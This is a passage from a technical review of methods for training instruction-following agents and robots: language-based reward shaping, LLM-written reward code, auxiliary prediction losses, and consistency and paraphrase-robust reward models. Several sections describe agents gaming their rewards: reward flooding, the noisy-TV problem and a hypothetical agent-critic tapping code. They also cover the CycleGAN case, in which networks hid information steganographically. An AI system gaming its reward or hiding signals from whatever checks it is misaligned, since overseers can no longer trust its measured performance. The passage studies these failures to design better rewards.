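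In the first two rows, language helped an agent that couldn't explore, which agrees with the earlier positive results. Once the agent had an exploration bonus, even a perfect language reward brought no significant improvement, and rewarding partial matches made learning much worse. In one room, the agent was supposed to fetch a key and then "walk through the door on the left". When it could earn language rewards in any order, it kept walking to the locked door without the key.

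Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a smaller difference between the total reward for a correct path and the total for a partly correct one. If a correct path earns 1, raising the reward for a partial match from 0 to 0.5 halves the difference that the agent can learn from, and the agent also learns to repeat the partial match. They expect learned rewards to have this fault in general, because models that score similarity, or the probability of a match, give some credit to near misses.

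Even a perfect language reward can limit an agent by favouring one solution. The RND agent found it could jump off a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder as instructed. The shortcut counts as a success unless the command was meant to specify the route.

These results don't directly refute LEARN's, because Huang and colleagues tested their own language reward on different tasks. They used three whole rooms, where PPO alone never succeeded. Goyal and colleagues used shorter tasks, on which PPO alone succeeded hundreds of times. Neither group compared LEARN with an exploration bonus on those shorter tasks, so we don't know how much of LEARN's gain would remain in that comparison. Huang and colleagues did find that language shaping beat RND in the easiest of their rooms. Their explanation also requires the agent to keep its reward for a partly correct path when the episode ends. A potential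 that ends at 0 would cancel that reward, but it could still mislead the agent early in training.

An exploration bonus does not always work well either. Wang and colleagues tried the RND bonus at three strengths in their grid worlds. On a smaller version of the key-and-door task, the agent succeeded 100% of the time with the weakest bonus and less than 15% of the time with the other two. On DoorKey-8×8, its success rate never rose above 1% with any of the three. The case against language shaping is therefore strongest where exploring widely is enough to find the goal, and weaker where the agent has to complete particular steps in order, provided that the shaping reward recognises those steps reliably.

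### Reward code written by language models

Writing bonuses by hand for every task takes time, so researchers began asking large language models (LLMs) to write them as code. Wang and colleagues describe two influential systems, both published in 2024. Text2Reward gave an LLM a description of the task and a compact representation of the environment, and the LLM wrote a program that computed a reward at every step. Eureka used GPT-4 to write many such programs and improved them by evolutionary search, testing hundreds of candidates in parallel simulations, keeping the better ones and producing new versions of them.

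Wang and colleagues wanted to know why programs of this kind fail. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for nine grid worlds and trained agents with PPO. In one condition, the LLM wrote the reward once. In another, it could revise the reward up to three times after short training runs of 500 episodes. These are some of the success rates, averaged over ten runs:

| Grid world | No shaping | Written once by LLM | Revised by LLM | Written by hand |
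|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most in worlds with keys and doors, where the useful intermediate steps are clear. In LavaGap and FourRooms, which mainly test navigation, agents did best without shaping. The quality of rewards written in one attempt also varied widely. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation between runs was 47 percentage points. In a separate experiment that retrained agents with the same reward programs, most of the variation came from the programs.

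The most damaging error was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In some programs, the LLM also got details of the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers for "turn left" and another action. Less often, the bonus was too small to guide the agent.

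After each short training run, a program checked for two warning signs. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested that the agent was collecting bonuses without finishing. An average reward and a success rate both below 0.1 suggested that the bonuses were too weak. The LLM received the warning, the results and its previous code, and wrote a new version. In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first version rewarded the agent for every step it held the key, and the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The first revision removed that reward, which brought success to 67%. The next increased the bonuses for the key and the door, which brought it to 78%. After full training with the last version, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

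The warnings may not have been the main reason for the improvement. When the LLM received only the numerical results and a request to do better, success was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without any diagnosis of the current program, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, the LLM had that list and a full description of the environment from the start. Revision then raised success on KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9% for Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% for Haiku. None of the six differences (three models on two tasks) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small evolutionary search with the same number of LLM calls did at least as well as the diagnostic method. The easiest improvement for a designer is therefore to describe the environment completely and list the known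 mistakes before the LLM starts writing.

The warnings can also do harm. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing the check for excess bonuses raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The check failed completely on simulated running robots, which earn reward for speed and have no defined success point. Their success rate was always recorded as 0 and their reward was high, so every run triggered the warning and the LLM removed useful parts of the reward.

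Potential-based shaping would prevent reward flooding by design, but Wang and colleagues did not require the LLM to use it. A designer could ask the LLM to write Φ instead of the reward and let fixed code compute the reward from the change in Φ. For DoorKey-8×8, Φ might be 0 without the key, 0.2 with it, 0.45 once the door is open and 0 when the episode ends. Standing still with the key would then give a slightly negative reward, and dropping the key would cancel the reward for picking it up, apart from discounting.

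Each of Wang and colleagues' programs was for a single task, so a program for an agent that follows commands also needs the command as input. If a room has a red door and a blue door, each with its own key, a potential that rises when the agent picks up either key encourages it to pick up the nearer one, even if that key opens the wrong door. The program has to raise the potential only for the key that opens the door named in the command.

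## Training the agent to predict as well as to act

An agent's predictions can be checked against its next observation, so training it to predict doesn't require a person or program that can recognise progress, as shaping rewards do. In the simulated rooms of Hermann and colleagues, an episode lasted up to 300 steps and gave the agent at most one reward, but every step produced a new 84 × 84 pixel image in three colours. Each image gave the network 21,168 numbers to predict, whether or not the agent ever picked up the right object.

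### Four auxiliary objectives

An earlier agent, UNREAL, from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), combined reinforcement learning with extra training tasks. Hermann and colleagues took two of its objectives and added two others.

The network predicted the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and the loss was the mean squared error over the pixels. The part of the network that made this prediction shared weights with the last layer of the policy, so training it also trained the agent's representation of its own actions.

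For word prediction, the network predicted the instruction word from the current view alone. The word predictor shared weights with the layer that encoded the instruction, so training it to predict "ladder" from an image of a ladder also changed how the network processed "ladder" in a command.

Reward prediction and value replay came from UNREAL. *DARLA* (2017) describes both methods. In reward prediction, the network learns to predict the next step's reward from three consecutive steps in memory. Value replay gives extra training to the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. AGILE later used reward prediction as a baseline.

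The network minimised the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + w_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + w_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} + w_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + w_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss. The researchers drew each weight at random between 0.1 and 1 for each run.

In the main test, the agent started equally far from two objects in a single room and received one of 59 words describing the target's shape, colour, pattern, relative size or relative shade. Picking the right object earned +1 and picking the wrong one −1, so random picks earned 0 on average. Hermann and colleagues ran each combination of objectives 16 times with different settings and reported the average of the best five runs. The agent trained with reinforcement learning alone learned nothing after millions of episodes, and the agent trained with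 all four objectives learned fastest.

Reporting only the best five of 16 runs hides how often a method fails. But that selection can't explain this contrast, because the results for the agent without auxiliary objectives also come from its best five runs.

The objectives probably helped mainly by teaching the agent to see and move. In another experiment, agents learned the names of 20 shapes. Agents that already knew two other words learned faster than agents that started from nothing, and two words are too few to have helped much as vocabulary. Agents that already knew 20 other words learned even faster, so knowing more language seems to help too.

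These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because few researchers would train such an agent from scratch. A pretrained VLM already connects the word "ladder" with pictures of ladders, so recent auxiliary objectives mostly train the agent to predict how the scene will change. *FutureNav* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained VLM for navigation with three such losses. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) attaches a video predictor to a VLA and removes the predictor after training.

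*VLANeXt Family* (2026) found that predicting the image eight steps ahead improved a VLA's actions but nearly tripled the computation needed for training. A loss that compared the frequencies in the predicted and demonstrated movements improved the actions slightly more and added almost no computation.

### Prediction as a reward

If accurate prediction earned reward, the kitchen robot would do best by facing a blank wall. Researchers call this the *dark room* problem. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) defines a dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest possible entropy. *SMiRL* (2019) shows that rewarding familiar states can still produce skilled behaviour in unstable environments, where an agent has to keep acting to stay in one. A kitchen is stable, so the same reward would favour doing nothing.

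*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misunderstanding, because surprise depends on what an agent expects, and most agents would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. But a designer would then have to give the robot a built-in expectation that the red cup will be on the shelf whenever somebody asks for that, which is as hard as writing the reward.

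Rewarding surprise has the opposite fault. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ predicts the features $\phi$ of the next image from the current image and action. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent with a reward only at the goal never found it, while agents with this curiosity reward as well typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently.

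The television attracts the agent because random channels stay unpredictable and the reward for watching them never runs out. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls the resulting policy reward hacking. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces the problem in a grid world where half the cells display 200 random bits on each visit. The best prediction for each bit is 0.5, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 however long the network trains. In the other half of the grid, the error can fall towards zero, and a reward based on error would fall with it.

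One solution is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error, since predictions of random bits don't improve. Another is to predict only features that the agent's actions influence. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves in a breeze, whose motion is unpredictable but irrelevant to the agent. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this second solution fails when the agent holds the television's remote control, because its actions then influence the noise.

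None of these rewards depends on the command. They may help a robot discover that cups can be moved, but they don't reward it for choosing the red cup when the command specifies that one.

### Low loss for the wrong reason

Using prediction as a loss removes the agent's direct incentive to watch television, but the network can still lower that loss without learning anything useful for the command. A cup that covers 8 × 8 pixels takes up 0.9% of an 84 × 84 image, so a network can get a low average error by predicting the walls and floor well and blurring the cup. Burda and colleagues found that curiosity based on raw pixels worked badly in every environment they compared, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors.

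If little moves between images, a predictor can score well by copying the current one. *ObjDream* (2026) checks for this by comparing its predictions of objects' future states with a baseline in which nothing changes. Its predictor consistently beat that baseline.

Word prediction has a similar weakness. Suppose the kitchen has cups in ten colours, two of which are on the table in each episode, and the command is always "put the [colour] cup on the shelf", so only one of the seven words varies. The loss in this table is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct word.

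| Word predictor | All words correct | Colour words correct | Loss per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 15 words equally likely | 7% | 7% | 2.71 |
| Knows the sentence pattern, ignores the scene | 87% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Also recognises the two cups | 93% | 50% | 0.10 |

About 91% of the possible improvement in the loss comes from memorising the sentence pattern. A designer who saw the loss fall from 2.71 to 0.33 might think the network had learned the colours, when it had not used the image at all. Scoring only the colour word makes it obvious whether the network has learned the colours or just the pattern.

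Putting many possible targets in each scene makes the policy use the command, but it leaves less for word prediction to learn from the view. If all ten cups were on the table, every colour would be equally likely, and even a network with perfect vision couldn't do better than the second row. Two cups out of ten is a reasonable compromise, because the view narrows ten colours to two and the policy still needs the command to choose between them.

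### Predicting the steps of a task

Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, chose a prediction target that the agent can't copy from its command. Their agents learned from demonstrations in BabyAI's hardest level. Each agent received the overall goal as text, and an auxiliary network had to predict the current step, such as "open the grey door". The training loss was the imitation loss plus 0.7 times the word-prediction loss. The agent didn't need the step descriptions after training.

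| Demonstrations | Success without step prediction | Success with step prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 39.9% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 40.2% | 70.3% |
| 100,000 | 48.4% | 78.6% |
| 200,000 | 68.7% | 81.8% |

These averages come from two training runs, or one for the two largest datasets, but the gains in the middle rows are much larger than the differences between runs. Other prediction targets were far less effective with 50,000 demonstrations. Predicting future actions gave 37.0%, and predicting the goal text the agent had already received gave 43.5%. So the benefit came from information in the step descriptions, and practice at predicting words was not enough.

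The descriptions also helped more than extra demonstrations. An agent trained on 25,000 demonstrations, half of them with descriptions of the steps, succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for one trained on 50,000 demonstrations without descriptions.

Success fell from 70.3% to 50.1% when the word predictor could use observations from after a step was finished. Recognising that a door has just opened is easier than working out that it needs opening, and the agent must do the latter when it acts.

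Hejna and colleagues also proposed a test for deciding whether a target is worth using. They trained the word predictor with the goal alone and then with the goal and the observations:

| Environment | Words correct, goal alone | Words correct, goal and observations | Agent's success without and with step prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, 50,000 demonstrations | 86.4% | 92.4% | 40.2%, 70.3% |
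| Crafting game, 3,300 demonstrations | 53.8% | 65.1% | 74.5%, 74.5% |
| ALFRED household tasks, 42,000 demonstrations | 96.9% | 99.0% | 28.3%, 28.5% |

In ALFRED, nearly all of the step descriptions were predictable from the goal, and predicting them didn't help. The crafting game had the largest gap between the two predictors, but prediction didn't improve success at this dataset size. With fewer demonstrations, it raised success by about five points. A small gap is therefore a good reason to look for another target, but a large gap doesn't guarantee an improvement.

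### Learning language by predicting observations

Some sentences help an agent without telling it what to do. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World with Language*, give the example "I put the bowls away". A robot that is cleaning up should move on to the next job, while one that is serving dinner should fetch the bowls. In both cases, the sentence helps the robot predict that the bowls are in the cabinet.

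The Dynalang agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The model receives one image and one word at each step. Its loss adds the errors in reconstructing the image, word and reward, and in predicting whether the episode continues. Two more terms train the model to predict its next internal state (weight 0.5) and to make its internal states easier to predict (weight 0.1). The second weight is presumably small because a network can make its states more predictable by leaving information out of them. The policy then trains on 15-step sequences that the world model generates.

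In HomeGrid, a grid world with 38 household tasks, Dynalang scored higher when it received hints about where things were, how bins opened or when to turn round. R2D2, an agent that learned to act on the language directly, did worse as the hints became more varied. However, these results come from only two training runs per method. In a simpler game, an agent that modelled only images and passed the text straight to its policy did much worse than Dynalang, which also supports putting language into the world model.

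An agent that learns to predict still needs an accurate reward to learn what commands mean. Dynalang uses a command such as "get the bottle" to help predict which action will earn reward, so a reward function that accepts any object would teach it the wrong meaning. In photographed homes, Dynalang followed more navigation instructions than R2D2, but Lin and colleagues say it was not yet competitive with the best methods, many of which used expert demonstrations.

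### Predicting a description of the state

A simulator can also generate the target text. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict five short lines about their position, goal, current subgoal, recent progress and inventory. Their method, STRAT, adds the average prediction loss over the text's 90 tokens to the PPO loss with a weight of 1. It was tested on 60 grid-world tasks with sparse rewards, split equally across four difficulty levels, with ten runs per task.

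On the easiest tasks, PPO without the predictions did as well as STRAT. STRAT did better on all 15 tasks at the second level and on about 40% of those at the third. Neither method solved the hardest tasks, in which the agent had to line up objects to create new ones.

The agent's return depended heavily on which lines it predicted. On a task from the second level, predicting only the goal and subgoal gave an average return of about 0.1, while predicting only position and progress worked about as well as predicting the full text. Nasir and colleagues compare the agent that predicted only the goal and subgoal to a person who knows which landmark to find but not where they are. A simpler explanation may be that the network could memorise the goal line, which never changed if each agent trained on a single task, as the separate learning curves suggest. The agents received no command, so the experiment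 is good evidence that state descriptions help with sparse rewards but provides little evidence about following instructions.

Blukis, Brukhim and colleagues (2018), in *Following High-level Navigation Instructions on a Simulated Quadcopter with Imitation Learning*, provide better evidence about instructions. Their quadcopter followed commands such as "go to the right side of the rock" in fields with 6 to 13 landmarks. They trained it to imitate an expert, with four auxiliary objectives that each had a weight of 0.1, and then removed one objective at a time:

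| Objective removed | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Locate the goal on the agent's internal map | 64.4% |
| Classify the visible objects | 50.0% |
| Identify the object and side named in the command | 41.2% |
| Decide which visible objects the command mentions | 5.7% |

The most important objective directly trained the network to match the command to the objects in view. A network that used only the words or only the image couldn't do well on it. Locating the goal depends on the same match, but removing the goal-location objective did much less harm. Blukis and colleagues suggest that the correct side of a landmark is fairly easy to learn once the network can identify the landmark. The drawback of the matching objective is that it requires correct matches for training. A simulator can provide them, but they note that such matches are hard to get in physical environments or for natural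 language.

### Choosing a target and a weight

For the kitchen robot, a good target would be the visible cup that the command names. Before using it, the designer should train the predictor once with both inputs, once without the image and once without the command. If removing an input barely changes the accuracy on new scenes, the target doesn't teach the network to use that input. Training on questions about the scene didn't help RoboFollow's policies follow commands, so a target that involves language isn't enough. The score should cover only the parts of the target that vary. In STRAT, only 24 of the 90 tokens vary, so a network could get 73% of all the tokens right by memorising the template.

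Published weights are a poor guide because they depend on the scale of the loss. Once the network has learned STRAT's 66 constant tokens, they add almost nothing to the average loss, so the weight of 1 is equivalent to 0.27 on the average loss of the other 24. A better way to choose the weight is to compare the sizes of the policy and prediction gradients in the shared layers. If these are 0.2 and 4, a weight of 0.05 on the prediction loss makes them equal. The comparison should wait until the agent has had some successes, because the policy's gradient can be close to zero before then, and matching it would reduce the prediction loss's weight to almost nothing when that loss is most needed.

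From there, the designer can try a few larger and smaller weights, including 0, running each several times. The best weight is the one that gives the highest success rate on new scenes and swapped commands, even if another gives a lower prediction loss. Nasir and colleagues found that agents trained with different weights learned at similar speeds but reached different final returns, so short trial runs may not be enough to choose a weight.

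### When prediction improves but behaviour does not

A network can learn to predict the future without using that knowledge to act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, found this in Fast-WAM, a robot policy that predicts future video only during training. They trained simple linear models to read the coming change in the scene from the network's features. Training with future prediction made this easier, especially in the deeper layers. They then erased the part of this information that the robot's action and joint positions didn't already explain. This changed the actions less than redrawing the random noise from which the network generates them.

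Their own model, RelayWAM, adds layers that use the command, the robot's state and the planned action to select relevant features and pass them to the part of the network that generates actions. The researchers tested it on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the lighting, camera angle and layout:

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 81.9% | 46.3% |
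| Future prediction | 97.6% | 51.5% |
| Relay layers | 96.3% | 56.4% |
| Both (RelayWAM) | 98.2% | 72.0% |

On LIBERO-Plus, future prediction added 5.2 points without the relay layers and 15.6 with them. But on ordinary LIBERO it added 15.7 points without the relay layers, so the original model must have benefited from the auxiliary loss. The loss may have improved the shallow layers, where the two objectives relied on the same features. On LIBERO-PRO's modified tasks, RelayWAM raised the success rate from Fast-WAM's 2.3% to a still low 18.8%.

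*Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) reports a related problem in navigation. When the agent used the same internal representation to predict the future and to choose actions, it came near the goal at some point in more episodes, but its success rate and SPL fell. Using separate representations for prediction and action worked better.

If the auxiliary loss falls but the success rate doesn't rise, the designer should first compare the predictor with one that lacks the image or the command. If the two score about the same, the target is too easy. If the full predictor is clearly better, a probe can check whether the policy's features contain the predicted information, and erasing that information can show whether the actions depend on it. If erasing it doesn't change the actions, the connection between prediction and action needs work, as in Fast-WAM. If the actions do change but success still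 doesn't improve, the cause is probably elsewhere, such as a reward given for the wrong cup or a gripper that keeps dropping the right one.

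## Rewarding consistent interpretation

An agent interprets commands consistently if it behaves the same way for sentences that mean the same thing and differently for sentences that mean different things. An agent that always does the same thing meets the first condition but not the second. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, observed this on a real robot arm. They trained VLA-Adapter, a small vision-language-action model, on six pickup and stacking tasks that all started from the same arrangement of objects. The arm made the same movement for every command and never succeeded, so paraphrasing the commands did not lower its success rate.

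The second condition needs pairs of commands that look alike but mean different things. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) uses such pairs to test reward models that score text. A model passes if it gives the higher score to the response that matches the instruction.

### A score that needs both halves

Suppose both cups are on the kitchen table and the robot hears one of three commands: "put the red cup on the shelf", "the red cup goes on the shelf" or "put the blue cup on the shelf". Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be how often the robot shelves different cups for the first two, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ how often it shelves different cups for the third command and one of the others. A simple score is

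$$C = D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}$$

| Policy | $D_{\text{same}}$ | $D_{\text{diff}}$ | Score | Commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shelves the red cup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Picks a cup at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Has memorised the first and third sentences, guesses on the second | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 83% |
| Understands all three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Mixes up red and blue every time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

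The last row is the reason that a consistency score can't replace a check for the right cup.

Yin and Zhang compare movements instead of outcomes. They measure how far the robot's planned actions shift when a paraphrase replaces the original command ($\Delta_{\text{para}}$) and when a command for another task replaces it ($\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$), and compute

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{wrong}} - \Delta_{\text{para}}}{\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + \Delta_{\text{para}}}$$

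π0.5 scored 0.60, VLA-Adapter 0.47 and SmolVLA, another small model, 0.30. Dividing by the sum makes it possible to compare models whose movements differ in scale. But a policy that moves a millimetre differently for a different task, and not at all differently for a paraphrase, would get a perfect 1. The score is also undefined for a policy that never varies. Their contrasting commands were easy to tell apart, such as "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". Changing only "red" to "blue" is a harder test.

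Rewarding consistency adds little if the designer already has a correct check for every sentence, because a policy that earns full reward on all three kitchen commands is consistent anyway. Training on more wordings, all scored by the same check, also gives the agent an incentive to be consistent. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested an explicit consistency term in training OpenVLA. With a weight of 1, the policy succeeded 84.4% of the time on the original commands and 81.6% on paraphrases. With a weight of 0.1, the figures were 81.2% and 82.4%. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, though, where a policy can do well without using the command.

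### Recovering the instruction from the path

A consistency reward is more useful when nobody has written a check that the agent carried out the whole command, as with directions through a building. *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) bases such a reward on the idea that if the agent followed the directions, someone should be able to guess them from its path alone.

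They first trained a second network, the *critic*, on Room-to-Room's human-written instructions and the paths they describe. The critic takes in a path and predicts the instruction word by word. They then froze it and trained the navigation agent, starting with imitation. During reinforcement learning, the agent reads an instruction *c* and walks a path τ, and the critic computes the probability that it would have produced *c* from τ. This probability is the *cycle-reconstruction reward*:

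$$R_{\text{cycle}} = p_{\text{critic}}(c \mid \tau), \qquad R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{goal}} + 2\,R_{\text{cycle}}$$

The goal reward, like Jain and colleagues', is based on progress toward the goal and on success. Wang and colleagues normalise the critic's probability for the instruction by the number of words. Otherwise, a 29-word instruction, the average length in the dataset, would receive a reward of about two billionths even if the critic gave every word a probability of a half.

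The critic needs the human demonstrations because it has no other way to learn which words go with which paths. An untrained critic would give "left" about the same probability whichever way the agent turned.

| Training | Success, familiar buildings | Success, unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.9% | 37.7% |
| Imitation, then goal reward | 67.6% | 40.6% |
| Imitation, then goal and cycle-reconstruction rewards | 67.4% | 42.5% |

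The critic's reward added 1.9 points in unfamiliar buildings and nothing in familiar ones. Wang and colleagues wanted a reward for following the route, but they measured only path length and how close the agent came to the goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent followed directions more faithfully.

A second experiment is better evidence that the critic's scores are informative. The agent practised in the unfamiliar buildings without being told where the goals were. It walked ten paths for each instruction, then learned to imitate the one the critic scored highest. Its success rate rose from 42.5% to 61.3%. The result isn't comparable with the others because this agent had practised in the buildings where it was tested, but the critic must often have picked a good path.

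The reward separates right from wrong behavior less clearly than it appears to, because most words in a command are easy to guess. Suppose a critic in the kitchen gives each of the six fixed words in "put the red cup on the shelf" a probability of 0.95. It gives "red" 0.9 if the robot shelved the red cup and 0.05 if it shelved the blue one. The geometric mean per word is 0.94 for the right cup and 0.62 for the wrong one, so the wrong cup earns two thirds as much. The designer could instead divide the probability of the actual command by the total for every command that fits the scene. With two possible commands, the right cup then earns 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05. This also helps with paraphrases. An unusual wording such as "the red cup goes on the shelf" gets a low probability whatever the robot does, but comparing it with "the blue cup goes on the shelf" cancels most of the effect of the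 wording.

### Private codes

If the critic keeps learning from the agent's own paths, both networks do better whenever the critic recovers the command, however it does so. The robot could tap once for "red" and twice for "blue", and the critic could learn to read the taps. The agent would then get nearly the full cycle-reconstruction reward without touching a cup. Since the critic has to recover the exact words, the agent could even earn a little more by adding a third tap for "goes", which would reward it for treating paraphrases differently.

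*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) documented a code of this kind between two image networks. One turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned the maps back into photographs. The networks were trained together, with a penalty for any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction. The reconstructions were suspiciously good. One had the right pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey.

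The first network had hidden the details in the map as faint, fine-grained variations in colour. Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a JPEG. Chu and colleagues attribute the code to a mismatch in information. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden details can't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph. Commands and paths have a similar mismatch, because "put" and "place" can both lead to the same path to the shelf. Other networks in the experiment penalised maps that looked unrealistic, but this only kept the code invisible. A task reward in the kitchen might likewise allow a code in small turns of the wrist, which would be harmless as long as the right cup still reached the shelf.

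Freezing the critic prevents the tapping code, since no human demonstrator tapped and the critic can't learn what taps mean. But it also prevents the critic's mistakes from being corrected. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent followed most of its directions but did not recognise the laundry room and stopped 5.5 m from the goal. The critic gave that path 0.54, slightly more than the 0.53 it gave a successful path on a different instruction. Successful paths scored higher on average, but an agent that trains against the critic for long enough can find failed paths that score well and repeat them. Wang and colleagues kept the goal reward alongside the critic's, and report that training on the critic's reward alone was unstable.

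Chu and colleagues also kept the trained map-to-photograph network fixed and searched for changes to its input. They found that imperceptible changes to almost any map could make the network produce a photograph of their choice. A frozen critic should be harder to exploit than this network, because joint training had made the network unusually sensitive and a robot can't set individual pixels in its camera image.

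### When the wording changes the reward

A reward that a VLM computes from a video and a sentence may change when the sentence is paraphrased, unlike a reward defined on the task itself. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the wording affects the reward. Its benchmark has 2,390 recordings of real robots, labeled with true progress, and 21,673 verified paraphrases of the goals, or about nine per recording. The paraphrases change individual words, the sentence structure, or whether the sentence describes an action or its result.

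Rewording alone could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. This instability was widespread in both proprietary and open models, and it grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it, but reward models trained specifically on robot trajectories were substantially more stable. *GridWM-Judge* reports the same weakness in VLMs that judge grid-world episodes. Their verdicts also change with the order of the evidence and the way the images are drawn.

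A reward model that scores paraphrases of the same command differently trains the policy to treat them differently too. If the reward model accepts a blue cup for "the red cup goes on the shelf" but not for "put the red cup on the shelf", a policy that shelves the nearest cup for the first sentence and the red cup for the second earns full reward. Adding a consistency bonus would only create a second reward that conflicts with the first, so the designer should repair the reward model first. A simple repair is to rewrite every command into one standard wording before scoring. Another is to score several paraphrases and average the scores, withholding the reward when they differ widely. Both repairs make the reward more consistent but not more accurate.

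### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed the training of the reward model itself. They worked with models that score a text response *y* to a prompt *x*. For each response they generated a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ and minimised

$$\big(RM(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(RM(x,y) - RM(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where *s* is the score in the training data and α is 10. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. They then tested how often the model preferred the better of two responses, on the original texts and on texts altered in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and changes of format.

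| Test set | Original texts: standard | Original texts: regularised | Altered texts: standard | Altered texts: regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Regularisation roughly halved the drop in performance caused by altering the hard chat texts, but more than half of that improvement came from the model doing worse on the originals. On the safety texts, the regularised model did worse on both the original and altered versions. Wu and colleagues point out that robustness should be measured alongside quality, since a perfectly robust model can still be useless. However, when each model picked the best of 64 responses or supplied training data, an LLM judge consistently preferred the regularised model's results, in up to 59%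 of comparisons.

For a robot, the natural version would keep the video fixed and paraphrase the command. That corresponds to paraphrasing the prompt, which worked less well than paraphrasing responses in Wu and colleagues' preliminary experiments. Training would also need contrasting commands, because the second term is zero for a model that gives every video the same score, and a large α pushes the model toward doing that. Training on each video twice, for example with a label of 1 for "put the red cup on the shelf" and 0 for "put the blue cup on the shelf", would counteract this.

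### How policies handle paraphrases

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested policies with 4,092 paraphrases of LIBERO-Goal's ten commands. The paraphrases fall into 43 types, which vary the wording of the action, the object or both. A language-blind policy can't score above about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, so a high score on the paraphrases is evidence that a policy both distinguishes different commands and treats paraphrases of the same command alike.

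| Policy | Original commands | Paraphrases | Failures that left the usual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 92.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 92.2% |
| π0.5, language model frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 79.5% |

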